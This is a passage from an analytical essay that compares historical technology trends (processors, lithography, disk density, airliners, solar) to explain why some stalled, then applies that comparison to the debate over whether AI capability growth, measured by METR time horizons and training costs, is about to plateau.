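**Resources needed for the next gain.** Comparing these resources with the value of the gain separates the cases well. Doubling a processor's clock speed takes about eight times the power, and doubling the speed of one core takes about four times the transistors. Doubling the number of cores takes only about twice the power and twice the transistors. Lithography kept improving even though the price of a tool rose from a few thousand dollars in the late 1960s to two or three million in the early 1990s. Features became more than ten times finer in each direction, so a tool could print hundreds of times as many of them on the same area, and the extra output paid for most of the price increase.

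The stalled trends all lacked **a competitive substitute** when they needed one. Solar manufacturers and designers of parallel chips already had new methods that fitted into existing factories. Lithography is again harder to explain. Features kept shrinking because engineers improved the old method, even though X-rays and electron beams never became competitive and extreme ultraviolet light came late.

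**Willingness to pay.** Airliner speed is the only one of the seven trends for which most buyers did not want further improvement at the price. Lack of demand can stop a trend, but the other three stalled trends did so even though customers would have bought faster processors and denser disks. Demand was also unusually steady in lithography, where Adner and Kapoor find that resolution explains 88 percent of the variation in tool prices.

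Computation per chip kept rising even though buyers who needed more computation could always buy more chips, so having an alternative does not separate the trends that bent from those that continued. Alternatives do help explain what happened after a trend stalled. Processor makers could add cores and airlines could save fuel, so few companies paid to restart the old trends. Disk makers had only weak alternatives to higher density, so Seagate kept working on heat-assisted recording for more than 20 years, and density growth has partly recovered.

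**Research funding.** Total research spending is a poor guide to progress on a particular metric, because a company can spend more on other goals. Intel's research spending roughly doubled from $4.8 billion in 2004 to $10.1 billion in 2012, while clock speeds barely moved. Redirected research matters in some other cases too. AI Impacts points out that several of the plateaus in its survey occurred during the Second World War, when governments changed research priorities.

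Regulation blocked a substitute in only one of the seven cases, airliners, and there only over land. Government policy helped the solar industry, as Germany and other countries subsidized buyers when modules were still expensive. One case in seven cannot show how often regulation causes stalls.

### The room left in the old method

Optical lithography suggests that two of these questions should be considered together, because a trend can survive without a competitive substitute if engineers can still improve the old method enough. Adner and Kapoor based their theory of substitution on the interaction between the two. The table shows how long each new lithography method took to overtake the old one in sales.

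| | Old method had little room to improve | Old method had much room to improve |
|---|---|---|
| New method worked with existing masks and resists | About 3 years | 7 years |
| New method needed new masks and resists | Delay until these are ready, then a rapid switch | More than 11 years |

Progress is at risk only when the old technology is close to exhaustion and its substitutes still have unsolved problems. Adner and Kapoor warn that industries in this position may stagnate. Lithography was in this position in the late 1970s, when electron beams and X-rays competed with a type of optical tool that had little room left to improve. The industry escaped because a third method, an optical tool with a different kind of lens, went on sale before anyone had solved the problems with electron beams and X-rays.

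Processor and disk makers were in the same position and found no third method in time. Airliners fit the theory less well, because it assumes that buyers want better performance on the metric. Still, all four stalled trends had both an exhausted method and an uncompetitive substitute, and none of the three continuing trends had both.

This rule is of limited use to a forecaster because part of it relies on hindsight. Adner and Kapoor judged how difficult a new method was by counting trade journal articles about its mask and resist problems, most of which a forecaster could have read at the time. But they measured the old method's room for improvement by how much it later improved. In 1977 most experts would have said that optical lithography had little room left to improve, and so would have misclassified it.

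How much an existing technology could still improve also depended on how badly the industry needed it to. The industry's 1991 roadmap listed 250 nanometers as the smallest feature size that 248-nanometer tools could reach. When the next generation of tools was late, chipmakers and their suppliers moved research money back to the existing one. The roadmap's limit fell to 150 nanometers in 1997 and 130 in 1999, and the tools reached 130 in 2001. Adner and Kapoor call this a "last resort" extension, because companies improved the old tools after the new ones had failed to arrive.

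The electrical engineer Fabian Pease concludes from the same history that a new technology must be ten times better than an established one to replace it. Researchers had used electron beams to draw lines narrower than 100 nanometers by 1960 and a 10-nanometer feature three years later, but the method never displaced light in mass production. Pease's requirement is too strict as a general rule. In the mid-1980s, tool makers introduced light with a wavelength only 16 percent shorter than before. Because it worked with existing masks and resists, tools using it overtook the older ones within seven years.

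### The choice of metric

Believers in stacked S-curves can object that clock frequency was the wrong metric because people buy computation, which kept getting cheaper. The table shows how much the choice of metric affects whether the trend appears to have bent. The first two rows describe ordinary processors and the last two describe graphics and AI chips. The last figure comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

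| Metric | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Clock frequency | 2004–2024 | 2.5% |
| Single-thread performance | 2003–2025 | about 15% |
| 32-bit computation per chip | 2008–2025 | 33% |
| AI chip performance per dollar | since 2023 | 49% |

Engineers have more ways to improve a broad metric than a narrow one, so broad trends should stall less often. A stall in clock frequency is therefore weak evidence that computation per dollar will stall. But progress on broad metrics can still be uneven. Epoch AI notes that performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to a new generation of chips.

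A claim that some metric will keep rising is almost impossible to refute if its defender can choose the metric afterward. Suppose a technology has five metrics, and each independently has an even chance of stalling in the next decade. The chance that at least one keeps rising is 31 in 32, or about 97 percent.

Critics can cheat in the same way, because the chance that at least one of the five stalls is also 97 percent. Someone who wanted to show that solar power had stagnated could ignore price and plot efficiency, which is limited to about 29 percent in an ordinary silicon cell. The stalled trends in this comparison may be cherry-picked too, since people chose them after they had stalled.

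A forecast is testable if the forecaster names the metric in advance. Kurzweil named calculations per second per dollar in 2001, so he can fairly cite the later growth of that metric. The same growth doesn't vindicate the engineers and journalists who predicted 10 GHz processors, because their metric was clock frequency.

Some buyers care about a narrower metric than the broadest one. Someone running an old sequential program still depends on single-thread performance, so a forecaster has to say whose needs the metric should represent.

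In *Nothing Lasts Forever*, the computer scientist Dan Reed compared processors with aircraft. He argued that every exponential trend ends at some physical or economic limit, and that innovation then shifts to other metrics. When airliners stopped getting faster, manufacturers made them larger, safer and more economical. He expected computing to shift similarly toward specialized chips and energy efficiency, and warned that supercomputers built by brute force might become an economic dead end, as Concorde did.

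Reed was right about the direction, since specialized chips did take over much of the growth, but his comparison leaves out how fast the new metric improves. Airliners became about a third more efficient in the 45 years after 1970, or less than 1 percent a year, while computation per chip grew by about a third every year. Airliners also stopped getting larger, and Boeing and Airbus have since stopped making Reed's examples of larger aircraft, the 747 and the A380. After a change of metric, progress can stay fast, as it did in computing, or become much slower, as it did in aviation.

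### Whether the bends were foreseeable

A forecaster can estimate how far known methods can go before they reach engineering limits, or can extend the past trend. For three of the seven metrics, both kinds of forecast exist for the same period. In the table, the extended trend for disks assumes growth of 40 percent a year from 10 gigabits per square inch in 2000.

| | Forecast from limits | Extended trend | Outcome |
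|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in single-thread performance, 1997–2014 | 7.5 times | 1,720 times | about 90 times |
| Disk density in 2021 (gigabits per square inch) | at most 800 | about 12,000 | about 1,150 |
| Gain in computation per chip, 2008–2018 | 3.7 to 7.9 times | 32 times | 26 times |

The forecast from limits was far more accurate than the trend line for disks, but less accurate for computation per chip. Both were off by more than a factor of ten for single-thread performance. In lithography, the forecast from limits was off by a factor of 36.

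These results can't show which method is better. A trend line will fail where a trend stalled and do well where it continued, so its score depends on how many cases of each kind someone picks. The larger tests in the previous section are a better guide to average accuracy, while the seven cases are more useful for studying why some engineering limits held and others did not.

The limits that held depended on quantities engineers could not change. Transistor leakage and the decay of magnetic grains both depend on thermal energy, which is fixed by the temperature of the room where a customer uses the machine. The steep rise in an airliner's drag depends on the speed of sound. The predicted limit in lithography failed because it depended on lens size, resist quality and chipmakers' skill, all of which improved. Henderson argues that experts had worked with these values for so long that they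 mistook current performance for an absolute limit.

Forecasters could use this distinction by listing every quantity in the formula for a limit and asking who might be able to change it. This method isn't foolproof, because engineers changed the design of both CMOS circuits and heat-assisted recording to get around a limit set by heat, even though the physical constants stayed the same.

Henderson notes that a belief in a technology's limits may be self-fulfilling, because companies that think a method is finished move their money elsewhere. If all tool makers had trusted the 1977 forecasts, optical lithography might have ended early.

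Forecasters also cannot correct for a general bias among experts, because experts' errors have gone in both directions. Most were too pessimistic about solar power, but Farmer and Lafond cite evidence that, for several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three.

### What seven cases can support

Seven cases are very few for testing six features. If every rating were a coin toss, any one feature would have a 1 in 64 chance of perfectly separating the four stalled trends from the three others, in one direction or the other. With six features, the chance of at least one perfect match is about 9 percent. Rules that combine two features, such as an exhausted method together with an uncompetitive substitute, fit by luck more often. Someone who tried every one- and two-feature rule could expect about one perfect match in every two sets of random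 ratings.

The ratings are also open to hindsight bias, because whoever assigns them knows how each case ended and can easily call a substitute uncompetitive after it has failed. The seven cases also overlap. Clock frequency, single-thread performance and computation per chip all depend on the same transistors, which depend on lithography, so there are perhaps four independent cases.

Trends may also move between the two groups. Disk density has moved partway from the bent group to the continuing one since 2021, and solar prices could move the other way if shipments stay flat. A stronger test would take many technologies at a fixed date in the past, have engineers rate them using only what people knew then, and check which ones stalled over the following 20 years.

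## The dispute over whether AI capability growth is about to bend

The seven trends compared in the previous section have mostly ended, but AI capabilities were still growing in 2026, and researchers disagreed about whether that growth was about to flatten. Much of the argument concerned one chart from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. The chart shows the length of tasks that the best models of each date could complete, measured by how long the tasks take people.

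### How METR measures a time horizon

METR gives the same tasks to people and to AI models. Most tasks come from software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program checks the results. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes a version with 228 tasks. About four engineers typically attempted each task, and METR defined its length as the geometric mean of the successful completion times. For 29 percent of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate.

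Each model then tries the tasks several times, and METR fits a curve to its results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = c − s × log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task in minutes, c reflects the model's ability, and s sets how quickly its success rate drops as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which p is one half. At that length the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(c/s) minutes. With c = 4.2 and s = 0.6, the horizon is 2⁷, or 128 minutes, and the model has a 23 percent chance of completing a task four times that long.

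A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though people often mistake it for the time a model can work alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model also doesn't have an even chance of success on every task whose length matches its horizon. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

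METR introduced the metric in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The paper found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that a straight line on a logarithmic chart fitted the data closely. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. At that pace, the horizon would reach a working month in a little over four years, and METR predicted that within five years AI would automate many software tasks of that length.

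### The argument for a plateau

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that METR's data supported a plateau just as well. They used 15 models, each among the best of its time, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1 Codex Max (November 2025). METR had written that a logistic curve fitted to its data would bend only in the distant future. Ge and colleagues fitted one whose inflection point, where growth on a linear chart is fastest, was June 6, 2025.

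They also proposed an explanation, in which two technologies multiply each other's effect:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base capability comes mainly from a model's size and training data. Reasoning capability comes from training a model with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering, as OpenAI did with o1, which it previewed in September 2024. Each factor follows its own S-curve, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. The fitted inflection points were November 21, 2024, for base capability and June 6, 2026, for reasoning.

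On this account, base capability began to level off as larger models became too expensive, and reasoning kept the overall trend going. Reasoning would soon level off too, and progress would flatten unless researchers made another breakthrough of similar size. The two-factor model stays close to METR's exponential trend until early July 2026 and then falls below it.

Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile the existing forecasts were. They called continued exponential growth plausible and did not claim to have proved that a plateau was coming. They gave the later version, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but still disclaimed any rigorous forecast.

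### A bend that rests on three models

Only three of the 15 models came out after June 6, 2025, so the evidence for a bend on that date depends heavily on them. The inflection point for reasoning lies more than six months after the newest model in the data.

Ge and colleagues' fitting method gave the newest models even more influence. They fitted their single S-curve by minimizing squared errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, so an error by a factor of two counts the same for an old model as for a new one. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes. A curve that put it at 24 seconds, a tenth of that, would miss by 3.6 minutes and add 13 to the sum of squares, while a miss of just 10 percent on GPT-5 would add 188.

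A curve that may be wrong by a factor of ten for the early models is poor evidence about whether the growth rate has changed, because the growth rate is the curve's slope on a logarithmic chart. This is true even though a forecaster may have good reason to care most about recent models.

Ge and colleagues also compared how well five curves matched the 15 horizons:

| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
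| Single S-curve | 27 |
| Two factors, both S-curves | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Two factors, both flexible splines | 512 |
| Two factors, both exponential | 2,875 |

Each curve was tested on the same data used to fit it, which favors curves with more adjustable parameters. METR's exponential has two, the single S-curve has three, and the model with two S-curves has six.

The model in the last row, which has two exponentials, reduces to a single exponential if γ₂ is close to zero, so with the right parameters it could match METR's error of 340. Its error was 2,875 because Ge and colleagues fitted the two-factor models to success and failure on individual tasks, then judged them by their errors on the horizons. They acknowledge that this comparison isn't fair. The high error is therefore not evidence against exponential growth.

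The single S-curve also implies a ceiling on the time horizon. If the curve passes through GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, that ceiling must be below about 4.6 hours, because a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point and GPT-5 came out two months after that point. METR had already added a model with a longer horizon, Claude Opus 4.5, to its chart in December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that this model could complete tasks of about five hours. It was not among the 15 models.

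Its successor, Opus 4.6, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, warns against taking that number literally, because the tasks had become too easy to show differences between the best models, and the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even the low end of that interval is above 4.6 hours.

### Why their product of S-curves is never exponential

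To show that staggered technologies can produce exponential growth followed by a plateau, Ge and colleagues proved a theorem about a simplified model. It multiplies k S-curves with inflection points evenly spaced at a distance α:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

Here x is time and σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) is a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1. This looks like the stack of S-curves described at the start, which adds up to a steady exponential as long as each new method arrives on time. But the growth rate of f is the derivative of its logarithm, and since the derivative of log σ(u) is 1 − σ(u), that rate is

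d/dx log f(x) = [1 − σ(x − α)] + [1 − σ(x − 2α)] + … + [1 − σ(x − kα)]

Every term starts near 1 and falls toward 0 as its technology saturates. No term ever rises, so the growth rate can only fall. With four technologies and inflection points at times 4, 8, 12 and 16, it falls as follows:

| Time | Technologies past their inflection point | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.98 |
| 6 | 1 | 3.00 |
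| 10 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 14 | 3 | 1.00 |
| 18 | 4 | 0.12 |

On a logarithmic chart, this curve bends downward throughout. It is nearly straight only before the first inflection point, when all four technologies are growing at full speed. Ge and colleagues write that progress "continues exponentially until the final inflection point", but also note that the base of the exponent shrinks along the way. They describe the middle phase as squared exponential growth. Because the squared term is negative, f follows the rising side of a bell curve rather than growing faster than an exponential.

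The growth rate falls because the model has every technology growing exponentially from the beginning, including those not yet invented. In a real stack, a method contributes nothing before it arrives, then multiplies performance by some amount and levels off. The factor 1 + γσ(x − iα) for the i-th method behaves this way, rising from about 1 to 1 + γ. If a new method arrives every α years, growth averages log(1 + γ)/α a year for as long as methods keep arriving. With γ = 9 and one method per decade, performance grows tenfold per decade.

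The two-factor model that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data does have this form for reasoning, so the growth it predicts can speed up when reasoning arrives. They dropped the "1 +" when they simplified the model for the theorem. The plateau in the theorem follows from its assumption that there are exactly k technologies. Ge and colleagues leave it to people who know the field to judge whether another technology will follow reasoning.

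### The acceleration after 2024

In the theorem's model, growth slows each time a technology matures. AI progress instead sped up when reasoning models arrived, according to Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026). The paper examined four metrics: METR's time horizons, an index that combines many benchmarks, an index of mathematics tests, and a set of machine-learning problems called WeirdML.

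Epoch AI fitted eight types of curve to data on models released up to a certain date, measured how well each curve predicted the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test. For three of the four metrics, two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the most accurate forecasts. Reasoning models started at a higher level, and their line was two to three times as steep. Epoch AI used the logarithm of time horizons, so a straight line for that metric means exponential growth.

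WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and allows no outside tools, and developers have not focused their recent training on such conditions. The data also include only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably. The three metrics that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so reinforcement learning is easiest to apply.

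Epoch AI looked for acceleration, and none of its eight candidate models was an S-curve. The broken-line and two-line models could have shown a slowdown but didn't. This is good evidence that growth had not slowed by spring 2026, though such a test cannot detect a ceiling that the data have not yet approached.

### METR's results of November 2026

By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and it then added longer and harder tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. On the new tasks with checkable answers, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours.

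The table compares this with the earlier forecasts. METR's original trend reaches a horizon of five to seven hours in July 2026, depending on the starting point. The figure for the two-factor model is a rough estimate. In that model, reasoning capability is halfway to its ceiling in July 2026, so it can at most double the horizon again, and base capability has little left to add.

| Forecast | Horizon in November 2026 |
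|---|---|
| Single S-curve | below 4.6 hours |
| Doubling every seven months from one hour in March 2025 | about 7 hours |
| Two-factor model | at most 10 to 16 hours |
| Measured | up to 27 hours |

The plateau predicted by the single S-curve did not happen. Horizons rose to about six times the curve's ceiling and nearly four times what METR's original trend implied. The two-factor model's forecast was also too low, but it allowed for more growth and put the start of the slowdown in July, so METR had only a few months of data to test that prediction.

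The comparison also mixes old tasks with new ones, and the new tasks may be easier for their length. The size of such an error is hard to know, but as a rough guide, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates that horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 if METR's human times were off by as much as individual people typically differ. Dividing 27 hours by 2.3 gives about 12 hours, which is within the two-factor model's range but still more than twice the single S-curve's ceiling.

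A plateau could nevertheless be close, because an S-curve still looks exponential at a tenth of its ceiling. Performance is then only 10 percent below the exponential, far less than the uncertainty in a single model's horizon. If horizons double every 3.6 months early on the curve, they would go from 10 to 50 percent of the ceiling in about 11 months, and their percentage growth rate would fall to half its early value.

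METR gives much the same reason for not fitting a logistic curve. When the data cover only the left side of the curve, small differences in the data lead to very different ceilings. This is a good objection to a fitted ceiling of 4.6 hours, but it also means METR's exponential fit can't rule out a ceiling of 270 hours.

### What the chart measures

Other critics object to the chart itself. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued in 2025 that the time a task takes people is not a general measure of how hard it is for a machine, and that a 50 percent success rate on software tasks does not support predictions about other kinds of work.

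Nguyen and Fithian used METR's own data to test how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for AI. They estimated the relationship from the results of 26 models instead of assuming that every doubling of task length adds the same difficulty. Longer tasks were generally harder, but difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

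GPT-4 was near the start of this easy stretch in 2023, and the best models had passed its end by early 2025, so some of the growth in that period was less impressive than it looked. This correction does not explain the faster growth since then, which occurred at horizons above 30 minutes, where difficulty rises more steadily with task length. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

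Long tasks pose a different problem, because few people have completed them under test conditions. In January 2026, METR had human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. METR (2026) also reported that the trend was somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation tried, though the horizons moved much more. An error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor shifts the line on a logarithmic chart up or down without changing its slope. Only an error that grows with task length would change the slope. Such an error could arise if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not check. The recorded times for hard tasks would then be too short, and true growth would be even faster.

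The objection about other kinds of work has stronger support. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says people share the chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR itself rejects that reading. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear goals, and models do worse when the work is messier or when people judge the quality of the whole result. Its estimates of how long tasks take humans are also based on people new to the project, who resemble freelance contractors more than experienced employees.

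METR's November report included some tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six leading models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees.

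Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about AI use inside their own companies. He uses the time horizon for 80 percent success, which is stricter than METR's usual 50 percent. Extrapolating from benchmark scores gives 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's estimate for real research tasks (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). For matched models, the ratios fall to 33 and 41.

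Performance on real work could start lower and still grow at the same rate, so a gap of this size does not by itself mean that growth is slowing. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted, which is direct evidence of slower growth in messy work. That evidence covers only four months, though, and an 80 percent horizon is very sensitive to tasks that no model could complete. If one real task in five is impossible because necessary information is missing, no model's success rate can exceed 80 percent at any task length.

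### How long an unexplained trend lasts

Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay of May 2026 is partly a reply to Ge and colleagues. He accepts that every exponential eventually flattens but points out that this need not happen at the moment someone is analyzing it. He compares their paper to the United Nations' birth rate projections, which repeatedly showed falling rates leveling off, and to energy forecasts, which every year showed the growth of solar power stopping.

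Alexander thinks the best forecast comes from understanding the process behind a trend. When forecasters lack that understanding, he recommends Lindy's law, the rule that a trend will last about as long again as it already has. He dates the current era of AI from 2019, so in 2026 the trend was seven years old and should continue for about another seven. He puts the chance that it ends within two years at 22 percent.

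To derive this figure, suppose that a trend lasts T years in total and that someone observes it at a random moment, when it is a years old. The fraction of its life that has passed, a/T, is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend has more than y years left if T is greater than a + y, which means that a/T is less than a/(a + y). The chance of that is

P(more than y years left) = a / (a + y)

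With a = 7 and y = 2, the chance of surviving two more years is 7/9, so the chance of ending in that time is 1 − 7/9 = 2/9, or 22 percent.

The chance of surviving another seven years is 7/14, or one half, so the median remaining life is seven years. Alexander also says "on average", but the mean is infinite because a few trends last extremely long. If we cap the remaining life at 100 years, the mean is 19 years, and with a cap of 1,000 years it is 35.

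A different distribution can give a seven-year-old trend a mean remaining life of seven years. If the chance of surviving y more years is (a/(a + y))², where a is the trend's age, the median remaining life is only 2.9 years and the chance of ending within two years is 40 percent. The result also depends on when the trend began. Alexander's rule counts from the trend's last change, and Epoch AI's study found one when reasoning models arrived in late 2024.

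| Trend dated from | Age in May 2026 | Chance of ending within two years, if the median is the age | If the mean is the age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 7 years | 22% | 40% |
| September 2024 | 1.7 years | 54% | 79% |

The faster trend since 2024 could end with a return to the older rate instead of a plateau. Alexander's rule covers any change in a trend's shape, including a further acceleration, so the chance of a stall is lower than these figures. At the rate found in AI Impacts' survey, one new plateau for every 26 years of progress, the chance of a stall over two years would be about 7 percent.

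The rule also assumes that the observer arrives at a random moment, but people started to study AI trends closely because progress had become so fast. The rule performs poorly when engineers know of a specific obstacle. In 2004, processor clock frequency had been rising for 25 years, so the rule would have implied a 7 percent chance that the growth would end within two years, when leakage and heat were already ending it. Alexander allows for such cases and asks anyone who predicts a plateau to explain what will cause it. Ge and colleagues offered a cause, the maturing of reasoning methods, but gave no reason to expect that no further advance would follow.

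## Which features of the stalled trends AI shares

Fitting curves to AI's past performance can't show whether a stall is near, because a steady exponential and an S-curve with a distant ceiling look the same so far. Forecasters can also check whether AI shares the conditions in which clock frequency, single-thread performance, airliner speed and disk density stalled. All four trends stalled when the next gain had become very expensive and no substitute could compete. Weak demand, a rival metric, redirected funding or regulation also contributed to some of the stalls.

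### The cost of the next gain

Developers can spend more computing power on a language model at three points. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. Then, in reinforcement learning, it practices on problems and gets a reward for correct solutions. During inference, when customers run the finished model, it can solve harder problems if it writes out a longer chain of reasoning first.

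The philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, used OpenAI's published charts to compare the gains from inference and reinforcement learning. On AIME, a mathematics contest, 100 times as much inference raised the score of OpenAI's o1 from about 20 to 80 percent. A hundred times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 percent would take 10,000 times as much. Ten times as much reinforcement learning gives about the same gain as tripling the length of the reasoning, and charts for the later models o3 and GPT-5 fit this rule.

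At first, developers could still benefit from scaling up reinforcement learning without adding much to the total computing power used for training, because they had been using so little for it. If reinforcement learning uses r times as much computing power as pre-training, increasing it tenfold multiplies the total by (1 + 10r) / (1 + r).

| Reinforcement learning before the increase, relative to pre-training | Total training cost multiplied by |
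|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 |
| 10% | 1.8 |
| 100% | 5.5 |
| 1,000% | 9.2 |

Each row gives roughly the same improvement. A chart the AI company xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that its Grok 4 model had already reached the third row. That November, Ord expected one or two more jumps in reasoning ability and then "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

He also estimated that matching the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, for which OpenAI used about 100 times as much pre-training, would take a million times as much reinforcement learning. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) report in *From AGI to ASI* that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. At that pace, a hundredfold increase takes a little over three years and a millionfold increase takes ten. The millionfold estimate is rough because Ord multiplied several rules of thumb, one of them from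 research on board games.

Ord has also studied the cost of running AI agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. He took a METR chart of performance against spending and divided the spending by each model's time horizon. At the limit of its ability, o3 cost about $350 for work that would take a human an hour, compared with $120 for a software engineer. Models with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour, so the best agents might become too expensive to use just as they become able to do long tasks.

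METR's records of individual runs are more favorable than Ord's estimates. Ord's method uses the spending limit needed to reach a given horizon, and that limit has to cover tasks much longer than the horizon. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, while his method implies a budget of more than $10. Across models, successful runs near the time horizon cost about 3 percent as much as the human work, with no upward trend. Horizons doubled about every three months even when a success counted only if it cost less than 1/32 of the human's pay. However, the 3 percent figure excludes failed runs, and models may succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks.

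The price of a fixed level of AI ability is also falling quickly. Genewein and colleagues cite one estimate that it has fallen five- to tenfold each year since 2023, and another that puts the yearly fall at 13-fold. At those rates, work that costs $100 this year would cost $8 to $20 next year. Competition between sellers explains some of the fall, but Genewein and colleagues conservatively expect better hardware and algorithms alone to cut the computing cost of a fixed task fourfold a year.

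Genewein and colleagues estimate that "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware, grows about tenfold a year. AI time horizons recently grew at about the same rate, so each doubling of the horizon took about twice the effective compute. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, each doubling took 3.8 times the effective compute. In processors, doubling the number of cores takes twice the transistors, and doubling the speed of one core takes four times as many. By this rough comparison, AI falls between core counts, which kept growing, and single-core speed, which stalled. AI's costs rise steeply if methods stay the same, but better methods have so far made up for much of the increase, as they did in optical lithography.

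### Whether reasoning models arrived in time

Ord thought reinforcement learning had kept progress going after gains from larger pre-training stalled. Ge and colleagues made a similar assumption in their two-S-curve model. If both were right, reasoning models were a substitute that became available in time, since OpenAI previewed o1 two months before the inflection point of Ge and colleagues' curve for base capability.

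Data published in November 2026 complicate this account. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the pre-training results of the company's models since GPT-3.5. He argues that pre-training is the source of a model's intelligence and that other methods mostly harness it. His metric, log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among 2.7 equally likely continuations, and the newer model's to a choice among 2.1.

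Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed this as rare evidence from inside a closed laboratory. Twelve days later Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published a curve for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and it also falls over time.

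Progress in pre-training slowed, but the method was not exhausted. Reasoning models improved performance in the meantime, and pre-training then sped up again. Similarly, toolmakers kept improving optical lithography after experts had written it off, whereas processor designers in 2004 found no way to keep improving their existing method.

This evidence is limited, partly because the acceleration covers less than a year. OpenAI also measured log-perplexity on its own program code, so part of the improvement may come from training on more code and might not extend to other text. No one can cleanly separate reinforcement learning's contribution to the earlier speedup from that of other changes. Epoch AI points out that developers increased their use of it in the same few months that they began training models to write out their reasoning and spending more on inference.

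Even if one substitute arrives on time, the next may not. Disk makers switched to perpendicular recording just as the old method reached its limits, then waited more than a decade for heat-assisted recording. Genewein and colleagues suggest several ways AI progress could continue, including new kinds of model, large groups of cooperating agents, and training on data that models generate by acting in simulations or the real world. The last is the furthest along, since reinforcement learning already partly works this way. A new kind of model would first have to outperform today's models in a laboratory. Pachocki thinks another wave of fundamental advances in pre-training could come as soon as 2027, but a developer's forecast is weak evidence that a substitute will be ready.

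### What buyers would pay for

Airlines turned down faster aircraft because few passengers would pay for the time saved. AI agents don't share this problem on tasks they can complete, because they cost a small fraction of the human work they replace. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) had AI models and human experts direct the same machine-learning research projects. An attempt by Anthropic's Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, while an expert's cost $9,123. A developer could charge several times as much for a better model and still undercut the expert.

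Buyers don't always need a better model, though. A company whose needs stay the same can cut its bill by 80 to 90 percent a year by buying the same ability as it gets cheaper. It can also save by waiting for newer models. When Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Opus 5.0, think for much longer between experiments, the total cost of a run rose by 53 percent and the model used experiments an estimated 38 percent more efficiently. The trend across new models delivers the same gain in about six weeks. The uncertainty in the estimate was large enough that the extra thinking may not have helped at all.

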